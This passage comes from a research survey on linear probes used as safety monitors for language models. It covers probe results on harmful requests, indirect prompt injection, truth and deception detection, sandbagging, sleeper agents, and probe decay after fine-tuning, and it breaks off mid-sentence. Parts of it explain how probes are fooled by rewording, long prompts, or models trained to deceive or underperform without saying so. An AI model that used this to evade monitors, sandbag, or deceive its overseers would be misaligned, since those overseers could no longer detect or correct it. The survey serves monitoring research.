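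Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest itself in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. The paper is mainly about reusing probes on later models, but it also compares probes on the base models with text classifiers. The probes were logistic regressions on activations averaged over the last eight tokens of each prompt. Tsatsos divided the prompts into eight groups, each containing related safe prompts and their unsafe contrasts, then trained on seven groups and tested on the eighth, so the test prompts involved different kinds of ambiguity from the training prompts.

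The text classifiers were logistic regressions on weighted counts of words, word pairs or short character sequences. The best one used character sequences and had an AUROC of 0.728. The probes had AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931 and beat that classifier in all eight groups for all four models, with average margins of 0.15 to 0.20. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.508, close to chance.

Tsatsos then trained classifiers on all of XSTest and tested them on prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench. Its "hard" set has 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but that automated moderation judged safe, and its "toxic" set has 655 prompts judged harmful. Tsatsos added 500 ordinary Alpaca instructions. In the table, the AUROC on OR-Bench measures how well each classifier separates toxic prompts from hard ones, and the last three columns give the share of prompts that each probe flagged at its default threshold.

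| Base model | AUROC on XSTest | AUROC on OR-Bench | Toxic flagged | Hard flagged | Alpaca flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 67% | 29% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 59% | 35% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 70% | 42% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 81% | 29% | 0% |
| Best text classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 | | | |

On OR-Bench, the probes' margin over the text classifier ranged from only 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.20 for Qwen2.5-32B across the four models. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful. Tsatsos concludes that they respond partly to how harmful a prompt seems. Some of these apparent errors may reflect wrong labels, since OR-Bench relies on automated moderation to decide which prompts are safe.

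The thresholds transferred worse than the rankings. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts. The probes' AUROCs show that they still ranked most toxic prompts above most benign ones, though this recall alone would make them look nearly as bad as those of Wang and colleagues.

The margins also depend on how strong the text classifier is. Everything in the activations comes from the text, so a probe can read "more than the words" only by extracting something a simpler classifier misses. A word-count classifier trained on 450 prompts can't use words that didn't appear in them, whereas a language model has learned what those words mean. Li and colleagues compared their probes with much stronger classifiers, language models trained to judge safety. Their best probes had an AUROC of 0.98 on harmful requests, only 0.018 above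 the best of these models. They chose both the probes and the comparison model after seeing the test results, so even this small gap is uncertain.

The results of Wang and Tsatsos suggest that the training data largely determines how much a probe depends on wording. Probes trained on data in which phrasing predicted the label flagged harmless rewrites with the same phrasing. Probes trained on XSTest, where alarming words appear in both classes, separated harmful from harmless prompts in new examples of this sort much better than a text classifier did. But XSTest breaks only some of the correlations between wording and harm, and the probes did considerably worse on OR-Bench. The two studies also used different layers, token positions and test sets, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the training data.

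### Changing only the training data

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, did isolate it for a related task, detecting indirect prompt injections. These are instructions that an attacker hides in an email, web page or file so that an AI agent will follow them. Kale and Vishwanath trained probes to detect whether an agent had just read one, using six open models in four simulated applications (banking, office work, Slack and travel booking).

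In the usual training data, the negative examples are other moments from the same attacked conversations. They differ from the positive examples in their position in the conversation and in how much text the agent has just read. A logistic regression on seven measures of this kind, with no access to the model or the content of the text, separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98.

Kale and Vishwanath added two kinds of negative example that break these correlations. A clean twin is the same moment in the same task without the injection. A look-alike has the formatting of an injection but contains a harmless notice. They also added some attacks without this formatting, so that formatting alone wouldn't predict the label. The table shows the median share of cases flagged at the default threshold by the same type of probe, trained with and without these additions.

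| Test cases | Usual data, familiar applications | Matched data, familiar applications | Usual data, new applications | Matched data, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins | 59% | 17% | 39% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alikes | 95% | 11% | 81% | 10% |
| Harmless instructions to a person | 81% | 33% | 58% | 15% |
| Attacks in plain text | 97% | 96% | 89% | 58% |

The first three rows are false alarms. In familiar applications, the new training data removed most of them and hardly affected how well the probes detected plain-text attacks. Harmless instructions to a person, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop, also caused fewer false alarms, even though none of the probes had trained on them. The probes had relied on shortcuts, and the same kind of linear classifier could find a better direction once the training data separated injections from the context they usually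 appear in.

The improvement was smaller in new applications, where the probes also flagged far fewer of the plain-text attacks. Formatting also still caused false alarms. In familiar applications, the probes flagged 49% of harmless notices written in two attack templates that had never appeared in harmless training examples, down from 92%.

The additional data also helped a text classifier, cutting the share of look-alikes it flagged from 81% to 4%. The classifier then separated attacks from clean twins at least as well as the probe did. The probe was better at detecting attacks without special formatting, but its main advantage was that its threshold carried over better to new applications. When Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold on the training applications, the probe caught 82% of the attacks that had fooled the agent in new applications, while the text classifier caught 38%.

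### Removing the textual cues

Another approach is to remove the suspected cues from the test data. *The Illusion of Intent*, a 2026 workshop paper, tests probes for malicious intent this way in several language models. After the researchers removed highly predictive words, the AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10. They also built pairs of harmful and harmless prompts with the same vocabulary, and standard probes did poorly on them. In a small pilot, training on such pairs made the probes more robust.

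The drop shows that the probes depended heavily on those words. But a probe that only counted keywords should have had an AUROC close to 0.5 after they were removed. As in the example with the reversed correlate, a score this far below chance suggests some other difference between the classes. That difference might be another feature of the original prompts, or the removal itself might have created it if the harmful prompts lost more words.

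*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* extends the question from harmful requests to model behaviours, including sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a task), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. In evaluations of these behaviours, the text often reveals whether the behaviour is present. For example, a system prompt may instruct the model to do badly, or the model may write in its reasoning that it intends to. When the researchers filtered out this evidence, the probes' AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points on a scale of 100, depending on the setting.

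They also trained models to show a behaviour without mentioning it. On these models, the AUROC fell from 0.74 in the unfiltered evaluation to 0.58 for bias, and from 0.89 to 0.51, roughly chance, for sandbagging. The extra training changed the models as well as their outputs, which may explain some of the drop. Even so, the result matters for monitoring, because a text monitor could already catch a model that states its intentions, and a probe would be most useful for a model that doesn't.

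### When the dataset is the label

Probes for other properties have the same problem when each class comes from its own dataset. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B 250 problems from each of three benchmarks, which they took to represent deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning. Abductive reasoning means inferring the best explanation for some observations. At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

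Each type of reasoning came from a single benchmark, so a probe trained to identify the benchmark would have the same labels. The abductive problems also have two answer options, while the others have four. The probe was still almost perfect on the four-option problems alone, so it didn't depend only on the number of options.

Sahoo and colleagues then used a regression to predict each activation from its benchmark, the number of options and the length of the model's response, and subtracted the prediction. A new probe trained on what was left was about 33.5% accurate, where chance is 33.3%. They conclude that the original separation came entirely from format.

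This conclusion goes too far, because the regression used the label. Predicting activations from the benchmark means predicting each class's mean activation, apart from a small effect of regularization. Subtracting the prediction therefore gives every class the same mean. In the example from the first section, the positive activations (3, 1) and (5, 1) have a mean of (4, 1), and subtracting it leaves (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The negative activations (1, 0) and (1, 2) become (0, −1) and (0, 1). Both means are now (0, 0), so the difference-of-means direction vanishes. Logistic regression also does best with all its weights at zero. The same would happen for any property, including one that the model does represent.

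Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that this step may have removed a genuine signal, and they suggest subtracting only the effects of option count and response length instead. Their other evidence is weaker. When they compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of the three types, it matched the intended type 42.5% of the time. Steering along the probe's directions worked no better than steering along random ones (p = 0.286), but they tested this on at most 15 problems. The study still shows that the perfect score isn't evidence of separate representations of reasoning types, because the benchmark explains it equally well.

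Separating a prompt's format from the property a probe is meant to detect requires data in which the two vary independently. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* uses a two-by-two design and some rewritten prompts to do this for probes meant to show whether a model can tell a test from ordinary use. The probes responded mainly to the structured format typical of benchmarks and failed to generalize across free-form prompts, regardless of style.

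### Is a shortcut good enough for monitoring?

Someone who runs a monitor could argue that a shortcut is good enough, since monitoring only requires that harm be decodable in the monitored traffic. If dangerous requests nearly always contain certain words or phrases, a probe that responds to that wording will catch them. False alarms also matter less if the probe is only used to select conversations for a slower system to check.

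The figures from Tsatsos partly support this reply. Suppose that in a million requests, 1,000 are harmful, 10,000 are harmless but sound alarming, and the rest are ordinary. If the Llama-3.1-8B probe flagged them at the same rates as the OR-Bench and Alpaca prompts, it would flag 590 harmful requests, 3,500 alarming ones and about 9,900 ordinary ones. The second system would have to check 1.4% of the traffic, and most of the false alarms would come from ordinary requests. But the probe would miss 41% of the harmful requests. If it blocked requests by itself, it would also refuse about a third of the harmless requests that sound alarming.

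Kale and Vishwanath found that a strict threshold can make a shortcut much less harmful. At the default threshold, a standard probe sent 31.5% of tool outputs in familiar applications to the second check, compared with 7.4% for the probe trained on matched data. But when they set the threshold in each new application to flag 1% of its normal tool outputs, the standard probe caught 87% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. The probe trained on matched data caught 74%, even though its direction was better targeted and it sent a similar number of outputs to the second check. The strict threshold was above the scores of most clean twins but below those of most successful attacks.

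*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes probes that flag harmless prompts for containing sensitive biological terms. A biologist might trigger such a monitor every day, even if its overall false-alarm rate is low. The paper's remedy is to require evidence from several parts of a text before the probe flags it as harmful.

The larger difficulty is that attackers can choose their words to evade a monitor. The correlation between phrasing and harm in a benchmark reflects how its creators wrote the prompts, and attackers have reason to write differently. The probes of Wang and colleagues missed most harmful prompts from new sources, even though nobody had written those prompts to evade detection. Kale and Vishwanath did not test attackers who adapt to the probe. An operator can control the number of false alarms by setting a threshold from ordinary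 traffic alone, but estimating how many attacks get through requires labelled attacks like those the monitor will face, including deliberately reworded ones.

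## Do probes for truth and deception carry over to new situations?

Nobody can collect labelled examples of every lie a model might tell, so a useful lie detector has to work on out-of-distribution data, which comes from a different source or situation than its training data. Researchers test this by keeping the model fixed and changing the data.

### Early signs of a general truth direction

Marks and Tegmark's truth directions carried over between topics and between some sentence structures. This suggested that a model might represent truth along a single direction, although all of their statements were simple factual claims.

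A truth probe would be most useful when a model answers wrongly despite having the information to answer correctly. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created such cases in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, which gave 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained the name Bob. In the addition questions, for example, Bob's rule accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

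Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. On Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the model's answer, so a probe could learn to predict either. On Bob's prompts, the two can differ. On questions where Alice and Bob disagree, an AUROC of 1 means that the probe predicts the correct answer, and 0 means that it predicts the answer given by Bob's rule.

In the middle layers, the probes usually followed the truth. In later layers, some followed the model's output instead, and a high score on Alice's prompts didn't rule this out. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where the probe's AUROC on Alice's prompts exceeded 0.5 by at least 95% as much as the best layer's did.

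They measured success as the share of a gap that the probe recovered:

gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's wrong answers, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. It ran the model on each question twice, once with each possible answer attached, and gave the activations from both runs to a logistic regression.

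In a harder test, probes trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions had to classify the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method scored 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap between the floor of 0.53 and the ceiling of 0.87. Ordinary logistic regression and difference-of-means probes recovered 68% and 69%.

These results show that a probe can recover the correct answer even when the model doesn't give it. But the fine-tuning also taught the models to answer the same kinds of question correctly for Alice, which may have made the correct answers easier for a probe to find. A model that has learned a fixed error for one name is also only a simple stand-in for a model that decides to lie.

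### Different tasks, different directions

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, studied probes for a related property, whether a model's own answer is correct. They trained the probes on seven sets of questions covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Probes transferred well among the general-knowledge sets, but AUROC dropped sharply for most other combinations.

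The cosine between two probes' directions, w₁·w₂ / (‖w₁‖ ‖w₂‖), measures how similar the directions are. Most cosines were below 0.5 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the main model. The probes for two general-knowledge datasets had a cosine above 0.7 and transferred well between those datasets. Across all pairs, the correlation between cosine and transfer was 0.59, so similarity of direction accounted for about 35% of the variation in transfer.

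A cosine just below 0.5 means an angle of about 60 degrees, which is too far from 90 to call "orthogonal". Two random directions in this model's 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Noise in the probes' directions also lowers cosines. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports directions closer to orthogonal. Across five models and three question sets, no pair had a cosine above 0.31, and most were within 0.17 of zero.

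Training on more varied questions didn't solve the problem. Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six question sets and tested it on the seventh, where it did much worse than a probe trained on the seventh set itself. They then used labelled data from the seventh set to find the best weighted sum of the probe directions from the other six, but this also did worse than the probe trained on the seventh set.

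A single probe trained on all seven sets did almost as well as the seven separate probes. This might look like evidence for a common truth direction, but separate directions can produce the same result. Suppose each set has its own direction and all seven are perpendicular. If w = w₁ + w₂ + … + w₇, the score of an example from the first set is

w·x = w₁·x + (w₂ + … + w₇)·x

The first term separates correct answers from incorrect ones. The second adds some noise but hardly differs between the two groups, so the probe still works. Azizian and colleagues got about the same AUROC by summing the weights of the seven separate probes.

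Poor transfer also makes it hard to set a threshold. Probes trained on six sets and used with the default threshold labeled 34% of wrong answers on the seventh set as correct on average, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. The most cautious calibration method tested reduced the average to 9%, but the probes then identified only 24% of the correct answers.

### Missing signal or wrong direction?

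In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 of 32 onwards, probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on new statements of the same form. But on statements with "not", such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes at layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. From the middle layers onwards, the same kind of probe handled negation well.

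The earlier calculation for two competing features explains this reversal. One feature is a general truth direction, and the other is a direction whose relation to truth reverses when a statement is negated. The two always agree when the training statements contain no "not", so a difference-of-means probe follows whichever moves the activations further. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general one about 10%. They were about equal at layer 12, and the general direction dominated in the middle layers.

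Poulis and colleagues then made the statements harder. In one set, each statement listed two cities, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." In another, each listed five, so the model had to count. At layer 25, a probe trained on the two-city statements had an AUROC of only 0.57 on the five-city ones.

This low score could mean that the activations don't contain the answer in a form a linear probe can read, or that they contain it along a direction the probe didn't learn. A new probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82, compared with about 0.57 for the first probe, so much of the information was available to a linear probe, but the first one had learned the wrong direction for reading it.

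The new probe still scored 0.18 below perfect. This may be because the model counted some lists wrongly, because the answer was present only in nonlinear form, or because 1,400 training examples were too few to fit 4,096 weights. The probe may also have used a feature that accompanies truth only in the five-city statements, so its score shows only that the label is decodable.

The two-city statements were also easier, since a model can verify them by checking whether both cities are in the country. The first probe may therefore never have learned anything about counting. Poulis and colleagues suspect this because the two-city probes became accurate at the same early layers as probes for simple facts.

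Transfer also depends on the prompt. Asking "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. But including a question improved transfer in some cases. Probes trained on two-step arithmetic transferred poorly without a question, but with one they had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple facts, negations and pairs of facts.

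### Deception probes

A model can say something false by mistake, so a deception probe has to detect more than falsehood. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using pairs of prompts. One prompt told the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other told it to pretend to be a deceptive one. They followed both prompts with the same factual statement as the model's reply, then trained the probe to distinguish the two cases using the reply's activations.

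The probes also worked in much richer scenarios, including one in which the model plays a trader that can hide insider trading from its boss. Their AUROCs were above 0.96 in several of these tests, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probes caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the experiment in *Did you lie?* and found a problem in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive replies. The correction doesn't affect the AUROC.

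Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tried the same pair of prompts with Gemma-2-9B-IT on ten deception datasets. AUROC averaged 0.689 but ranged from 0.374 to 0.984. The probe did best on a game in which the model is told to convince the user of something false about itself. It did worst on a part of the MASK honesty benchmark in which the prompt pressures the model to misstate facts it knows. It also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

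Probes trained on each dataset's own examples had AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. As with the city statements, the activations contained label information that the transferred probe did not capture.

Natarajan and colleagues then trained 2,000 probes with different prompts, factual statements, layers and choices of tokens. The prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, the statements 2.5% and the layer 2.7%. The researchers conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive rather than the content of a statement. But the design could produce this result without any representation of intent. Both classes contain the same statements and differ only in their prompts, so the choice of prompt would probably matter most even if the probes detected play-acting instead.

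Prompts aimed at a particular kind of deception, such as bluffing or concealment, worked better. Using the best prompt for each dataset raised the average AUROC to 0.797, but this figure is inflated because the researchers chose the prompts after seeing the results. When they chose the best prompt using half of a dataset, it also ranked first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. A single prompt chosen in advance for all ten datasets reached only 0.721.

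Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found even larger differences between kinds of lie in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. One probe used the activations of the reply, and another used the activations after a follow-up question, "Was your last response deceptive?", with the answer "No" already filled in. The table gives AUROCs for probes about two-thirds of the way through the model. The last column is for follow-up probes trained on half of the same dataset and tested on the other half.

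| Lie | Reply probe, trained elsewhere | Follow-up probe, trained elsewhere | Follow-up probe, same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity when told to | 0.84 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.56 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Denying knowledge of a hazardous fact | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

In the last row, both transferred probes scored most honest replies above most lies, possibly because they responded to misconduct in general. The honest reply in this dataset admits to dangerous knowledge when talking to a user with harmful intentions, so it may resemble misconduct more than the lie does.

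### Finding the part that transfers

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, investigated why a probe misses a signal that is present. They trained probes on deceptive role-play in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on insider trading and sandbagging. They rewrote each activation in terms of the top 100 principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the training activations vary along them.

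They then restricted the probe to some of these components. They added one component at a time, picking whichever most improved the AUROC on labelled examples from the new dataset. The probe's weights still came only from the role-play data. The resulting probes used 7 to 14 components and did nearly as well as probes trained on the new data.

| Training data and components | False report about insider trading | Sandbagging |
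|---|---|---|
| Role-play, full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-play, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Role-play, components chosen using labels from the new data | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| New data, all 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The role-play data was therefore enough to learn weights that transferred, but only after the search had excluded most of the components. Choosing the components with the largest weights in the role-play probe gave no improvement over the full activations, apparently because those components were specific to role-play.

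The search needs labels from the new situation, which a developer may not have. Yoo and Skapars therefore showed a language model the role-play examples with the highest and lowest values on each component and asked it to rate how likely the contrast was to generalize. Probes restricted to the 19 top-rated components closed 78% of the gap to the search result on insider trading, but only 25% on sandbagging.

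### What do the labels mark?

All of these scores measure agreement with a dataset's labels, and a label of "deceptive" may not mean the model intended to deceive anyone. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), for example, uses data in which a reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and wrongly answered a question it otherwise gets right. Such a model may simply be doing what the user asked.

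Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve a goal.

A model can learn to make false statements automatically. For example, researchers have fine-tuned a model to give wrong answers to users named Alice, but the model may not be trying to make Alice believe anything.

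A model that says something false may also be playing a character. In one MASK prompt, the model plays a secret service agent, and the president asks it about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a false assurance, but it also described the agent's posture and facial expression, as if writing a story. MASK would label this reply dishonest, although writing a character who lies isn't the same as lying to the reader.

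Finally, a prompt can change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, they found it very difficult to make Gemini drop the claim. The claim contradicted what Gemini would normally say, but it may have been sincere in that conversation.

Wrong labels can make a probe that detects the wrong feature score higher than one that detects deception. Suppose 60% of the examples labelled deceptive involve real intent to deceive and the other 40% are only role-play. Suppose also that all of them contain an instruction to play a part, and none of the honest examples do. A perfect detector of intent would score the role-play like the honest examples, so its AUROC would be 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A probe that only detected the instruction would have an AUROC of 1.

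One response is to look for false statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its motive. This is easier to define, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that others had fine-tuned to lie or hide something, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to conceal.

They then trained 13 models of their own and checked the models' hidden beliefs by reading their written reasoning. One model learned to believe that the user was a woman and to deny knowing this. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it reasoned that the user was female and used the feminine form, *je suis allée*. When asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender.

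On these models, Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and on honest replies. A probe like Goldowsky-Dill's scored 0.50, which is chance, and an older method based on the probabilities of the model's answers scored 0.52. A new probe, trained on conversations that included a follow-up question about lying, scored 0.65. The same three methods had scored 0.81 to 0.85 on lies the underlying models told when prompted to lie.

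A language model that read the written reasoning did best, at 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had selected beliefs that appeared in that reasoning. Smith and colleagues raise the same concern about taking labels from written reasoning, because any deception that a model doesn't write down gets labelled as honest.

### Replies the model did not write

Many probes are trained on off-policy data, meaning replies that the monitored model didn't write. In the experiments with honest and deceptive prompts, the researchers inserted the factual statements, while the model wrote the test replies.

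This can introduce another correlate. A true statement is natural from a model told to be honest but surprising from one told to deceive, so a probe could learn to detect surprise. Natarajan and colleagues reduced this risk by leaving out the last five tokens of each reply. For "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", the probe receives activations only up to a point where the statement could still turn out true or false.

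On-policy data can be hard to obtain for the behaviours that matter most. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team had to find out which models were deliberately underperforming. The team couldn't be sure that a suspect model was doing its best on any task, so it had no reliable honest examples from that model. The researchers later trained probes on transcripts from a smaller model.

These probes can also perform worse when the subject matter changes. Kirch and colleagues (2026) tested probes for eight behaviours, and the AUROC of the deception probes fell the most when the domain of the data changed.

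### From short prompts to long ones

Input length can make a probe fail even if its direction is still good. Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The short attack prompts had fewer than 10,000 tokens. For the long ones, the researchers placed a harmful request before, after or within large amounts of ordinary code, producing prompts close to the model's limit of about a million tokens.

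Their simplest probe, which averages a linear score over all tokens, missed 13.69% of the short attacks and 99.13% of the long ones. Suppose an attack has 1,000 tokens that each score 4, and ordinary code scores −1 per token. The attack alone averages 4, but with 899,000 tokens of code around it, the average falls to (4,000 − 899,000) / 900,000, or about −0.99.

Taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt avoids this dilution but causes more false alarms. If each token in a harmless prompt independently had a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, a 5,000-token prompt would trigger a false alarm 0.5% of the time, and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time.

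The results show the same trade-off. The second probe in the table is trained the same way as the first, but its final score is the maximum of a moving average. The last three are nonlinear and learn how much weight to give each token. The rolling version computes weighted averages over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
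|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Rolling attention | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |

The second row shows that the linear scores of individual tokens still carried a signal in long prompts, but averaging hid it. Training on long prompts also solved the problem but cost 22 times as much, because the activations no longer fit in the processors' memory. The rolling probe did almost as well when trained only on short prompts.

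The rolling probe still missed many reworded attacks. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote short attacks as part of a story, the rolling probe missed 42.46% of them, only slightly fewer than the averaging probe, which missed 47.56%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the same requests, missed 20.65%.

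## Does a probe still work after the model is fine-tuned?

The experiments on truth and deception kept the model fixed and changed the data. When a probe is used as a monitor, the prompts often stay much the same, but the developer fine-tunes or compresses the model, so the frozen probe receives activations from different weights. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, some frozen probes lost almost no performance after the model had trained on 800,000 further examples, while others lost nearly 0.10 of AUROC after 256.

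### Models with a common ancestor

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models they had trained to behave normally until a trigger appears and then harmfully. According to Tsatsos, the difference between a model's mean activations on two contrasting prompts gave a direction that detected the trigger. A direction from one sleeper agent also worked on agents with different hidden goals, but only if they shared a base model.

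A common base model probably matters because fine-tuning starts from the existing weights. Two separately pretrained models may both represent a property, but we have no reason to expect them to use the same direction for it. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) moved ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, whose activation vectors both have 4,096 dimensions. The probes did no better than chance on trivia questions and safety labels.

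Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, tested whether probes trained on a base model still work on its instruction-tuned version. Base models will estimate things like a country's average IQ, but instruction-tuned models often refuse. For each of three base models, the researchers trained a linear regression to predict the number the model gave when asked directly. The regression's input was the model's activation at the last token of a prompt made up of "This document describes" and the name of a country, an occupation, a politician or an invented person. They then applied the regression, without retraining, to the instruction-tuned model's activations and compared its predictions with answers extracted from that model using a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals.

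For many attributes of countries and occupations, the frozen probes did about as well as native probes, which are trained from scratch on the version being tested. Predictions from native probes for a country's average IQ had correlations above 0.8 with the extracted answers. The frozen probes often did much worse on politicians and invented names, but native probes tended to do poorly there too.

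These correlations may overstate how well the probes would generalize. Shrivastava and Holtzman treated the instruction-tuned model's answers as the held-out data, so they apparently tested the probes on the same countries and occupations used for training. A probe that had memorized the base model's number for France could succeed if the activation for France had barely changed and the two models gave similar answers. Its success would show that the activations persist through fine-tuning, but not that the probe had learned a general direction for the attribute.

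### Twelve updates and four monitors

Duan ran the largest test of routine updates, using two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each of four monitors was a logistic regression on the activation at the final token of the prompt:

- The harmfulness monitor separated harmful prompts from harmless ones in WildGuardMix, a public dataset.
- The privacy monitor separated texts that contained personal information from texts that did not.
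- The high-stakes monitor used artificial prompts with matched high-stakes and low-stakes versions of the same topics.
- The refusal-compliance monitor separated XSTest's unsafe prompts from its safe ones. Despite its name, it predicts the label of the prompt, not whether the model refuses.

Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantization. Three were LoRA adapters, which Duan trained to follow general instructions, to refuse unsafe requests, or to remove personal information from text. Three were the same adapters merged into the model, which then stores the sum W + BA instead of keeping BA separate. The last was a safety adapter trained with QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a model already quantized to 4 bits.

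Duan calls each combination of model, monitor, update, layer and training subsample a cell. The full design had 2 models × 4 monitors × 12 updates × 6 layers × 5 subsamples = 2,880 cells, but three of the quantized versions were unavailable for Gemma, which left 2,520. In all 2,520, the probe had an AUROC of at least 0.75 before the update.

Before the full run, Duan set two definitions of failure. A big drop is a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05, and an operational failure is an AUROC below 0.70 after the update, whatever it was before.

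| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit or 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights only (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

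Quantization rarely caused a big drop in probe performance, but fine-tuning often did. For any big-drop cutoff between 0.03 and 0.07, the rate of big drops stayed below 7% for quantization and above 35% for each fine-tuning method. This is probably because quantization is meant to keep the model's outputs the same, which tends to preserve its activations too, while fine-tuning is meant to change the outputs.

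There is less independent evidence here than the number of cells suggests. Each model had only four separately trained adapters. The five probes for each layer were trained on overlapping samples. Merging an adapter hardly changes what the model computes, so 98% of the cells with a big drop under either LoRA or merged LoRA had one under both. Duan's confidence intervals treat the cells as independent, so they are too narrow. In a partial check, three independently trained safety adapters gave median changes within 0.024 of each other.

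The higher rate for QLoRA may come from the safety data rather than from training on a quantized model. The only QLoRA adapter was trained for safety, while the LoRA figure averages over three kinds of training.

### Which monitors lost most

The privacy monitor failed far more often than the others. The table gives medians over 630 cells for each monitor, with recall measured at a false-positive rate of 1%.

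| Monitor | AUROC before | Change in AUROC | Change in recall | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points | 7.9% | 0% |

A third of these cells involve quantization, which lowers the overall rates because it caused only 16 big drops across all four monitors. Fine-tuning must therefore have caused at least 344 of the 360 big drops for privacy, which is at least 82% of the 420 fine-tuned privacy cells. By the same reasoning, between 8% and 12% of the fine-tuned refusal-compliance cells had big drops.

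Part of the difference comes from where each monitor started. If the scores of each class follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the class means are δ apart, then

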